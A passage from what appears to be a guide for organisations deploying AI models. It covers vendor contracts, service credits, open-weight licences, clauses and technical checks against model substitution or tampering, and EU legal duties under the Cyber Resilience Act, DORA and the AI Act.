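To get even a service credit, the deployer has to notice the breach and prove it in time. Google requires a claim within 30 days and Microsoft within 60 days, while AWS allows until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. All three require details of the failures. AWS and Google specifically ask for the customer's logs, so a deployer that deletes its logs after two weeks could lose a valid claim.

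OpenAI may move some Fast mode requests to the slower standard tier, so each reply has a field that identifies the service tier that handled the request. A customer that did not save the original reply cannot work out the tier from its current settings. For the same reason, it helps to save any model name or version that a vendor returns with an answer.

The contract may also restrict how the deployer looks for evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from reverse engineering their services, and OpenAI's definition includes attempts to discover the "underlying components of the Services". A vendor could argue that testing for a changed model breaks this rule. That argument seems weak if the deployer only compares ordinary answers over time, but written permission for such tests would prevent the dispute.

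A contract with a supplier does not bind someone impersonating that supplier. Whoever published the false Privacy Filter had no agreement with the people who downloaded it, and OpenAI's customer contracts do not make OpenAI responsible for files that someone else released under a similar name. The deployer may have a legal claim against the impostor, but it must first identify them.

Contracts often make the deployer responsible if an attacker uses the deployer's accounts. Anthropic's customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. Microsoft's SLA excludes problems caused by anyone who enters Microsoft's network with the customer's passwords.

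The vendor's own suppliers may owe the deployer nothing. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for features that other companies offer through its services. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so a company that buys from an intermediary may be unable to claim against OpenAI directly. If a reseller sells Google's service, Google gives any credit to the reseller, and the deployer depends on its contract with the reseller for any share.

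Terms can also change during the relationship. Changes to Anthropic's terms usually take effect 30 days after it posts the new version. Microsoft keeps its SLA unchanged during the initial subscription term and gives at least 90 days' notice of changes that significantly disadvantage customers. OWASP recommends regularly checking suppliers for changes in their terms and security. The deployer should save a dated copy of the terms at each renewal, because a later dispute may depend on the old wording.

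### Open-weight licences

A deployer that downloads an open-weight model usually has a licence but no supply contract. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which many model publishers use, provide the material "as is" and exclude most liability. Under these licences, the publisher does not promise that the model works, is free of malware or will be repaired. Some laws limit these exclusions, but a deployer that has paid the publisher nothing should not plan on compensation.

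Renting machines from a cloud company does not secure a model's integrity, because a tampered model that answers requests can still meet an uptime target. Google Cloud's *Gemini Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets a 99.5% uptime target for a customer's own model if it runs on at least two nodes. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Service Level Agreement* likewise covers the availability of endpoints with more than one machine behind them.

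The Apache licence allows anyone who redistributes the material to sell a warranty for it. A deployer could therefore pay a distributor to check each release, sign it and accept liability if the files do not match the publisher's. The warranty would be most useful if it covered the exact quantised copy that the deployer runs, which the publisher's signature does not cover.

### What a better contract can add

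Standard terms are weak, so a deployer has reason to negotiate. It needs the publisher's cooperation to obtain some kinds of evidence, and it can pay the publisher to agree to sign releases, report stolen keys and admit auditors to a data centre.

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, publishes a catalogue of AI threats. Its entry *Model supply-chain tampering* recommends contract terms on liability and supply-chain integrity as one control against tampered models, alongside technical controls such as restricted access to model files.

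OpenAI's government agreement is evidence that a large buyer can get better terms. Under an addendum, a material reduction in services takes effect for the government only if it consents. The main text entitles the buyer to a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the buyer has paid for. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement included neither term. A company that spends $20,000 a month has less bargaining power, but it can still compare standard terms before choosing a vendor.

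Contracts can also make cheating less profitable. Suppose a vendor would save $6,000 a month by substituting a cheaper model, and the deployer has a 20% chance of detecting it that month. The penalty would have to exceed $30,000 to outweigh the saving, because 20% of $30,000 is $6,000. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 80%, a penalty above $7,500 is enough. This example leaves out the vendor's reputation, which may matter more to a large company than the penalty. It also assumes the vendor substitutes the model deliberately, and a penalty has less effect on accidents.

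Each clause needs a check that can reveal a breach:

| Clause | Technical check |
|---|---|
| The vendor signs a manifest for every release with a key named in the contract | The deployer's servers reject files that fail verification with that key |
| The vendor keeps the weights, precision, system prompt and settings the same under each version name | The deployer compares regular test answers with a baseline, using a method both sides have agreed |
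| The vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes, including changes to routing and safety classifiers | The deployer compares the dates of its alarms with the dates of signed notices |
| The vendor reports suspected tampering or key theft within 24 hours and lists the affected digests | The deployer searches its update records for those digests and blocks the files |
| The vendor keeps its releases and change logs for three years | An outside service timestamps a digest of the logs each month, which exposes later edits |
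| An independent auditor may inspect the serving machines | The auditor chooses machines without warning and computes the digests of the files they have loaded |
| The deployer may run monitoring tests | The deployer logs its test requests to show that it followed the agreed method |
| The vendor imposes the same duties on companies that convert or host the model for it | Each company signs a manifest of the files it passes on, and the deployer checks every signature |

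The periods in the table are examples, not legal standards. A hospital may need faster incident reports than a company that uses a model to sort marketing emails.

A promise that the model will "stay the same" leaves too much to argue about. The contract should specify the test prompts, the number of samples and the result that counts as a breach. It should also require that a second, independent test also detect a breach before any penalty applies, so that an honest vendor is not penalized for a chance result.

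Audits are particularly useful for closed models, because an auditor can examine files that the vendor will not give to customers. If 10% of a vendor's machines run a substitute model, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. The visit must be unannounced, or the vendor could restore the correct files beforehand.

Under its agreement, OpenAI gives customers a copy of its latest independent audit reports at most once a year. The reports cover its security policies, procedures and controls. They can give a deployer more confidence in how OpenAI protects its systems, but they do not establish which model answered a particular request.

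The contract should also let the deployer leave quickly after a proven substitution or a missing security notice. A right to switch vendors at once may be worth more than a credit towards another month of the same service. To use that right, the deployer needs an alternative it has already tested.

### What the law requires regardless of the contract

Some EU laws impose duties that a vendor's standard terms cannot remove. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, which include software and connected devices. Its main rule on suppliers is in the chapter that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces as *Obligations of Economic Operators*. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build other parties' components into a product, so that those components do not compromise the product's security.

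The rule also applies to open-source components, including those that nobody supplies commercially. *Who is responsible for CRA compliance of third-party or Open Source components*, published by OSADL, an organisation for open-source software in industry, explains that this prevents modular construction from weakening a product's security. OSADL takes "component" to mean both software and hardware. That clearly includes the program that runs a model, but it is less clear how the law treats a file of weights on its own.

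A deployer that sells a product containing a model may therefore have to check the model's supplier, even if the licence disclaims everything. A company that only uses a model internally is generally not a manufacturer under the Act. As adopted, the Act requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, and most other duties, including due diligence on components, apply from 11 December 2027.

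The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others assess open-source software against the Act's requirements. An attestation could help with due diligence, but the deployer would still need a digest or signature to confirm that it had received the assessed version.

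Banks, insurers and many other financial firms in the EU have more specific duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 30 requires their written contracts with technology suppliers to describe service levels and oblige the supplier to help during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. An insurer that uses a hosted model to assess claims may therefore have a legal reason to insist on terms that other customers must negotiate. DORA does not specifically require signed model releases, so the insurer should add that clause itself.

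Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

The agreement matters because, as Punzi and colleagues point out, the provider of a high-risk system remains responsible for compliance. The provider's duties include ensuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and an unannounced model update could affect all three. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies should check which date now applies to their system.

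Official guidance can help a deployer justify its demands to a supplier, although it is not binding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partner agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. The guidelines advise organisations to obtain models and other components from verified developers and to hold AI suppliers to the same security standards as their other software suppliers. For the most important systems, they recommend being ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier does not meet those standards.
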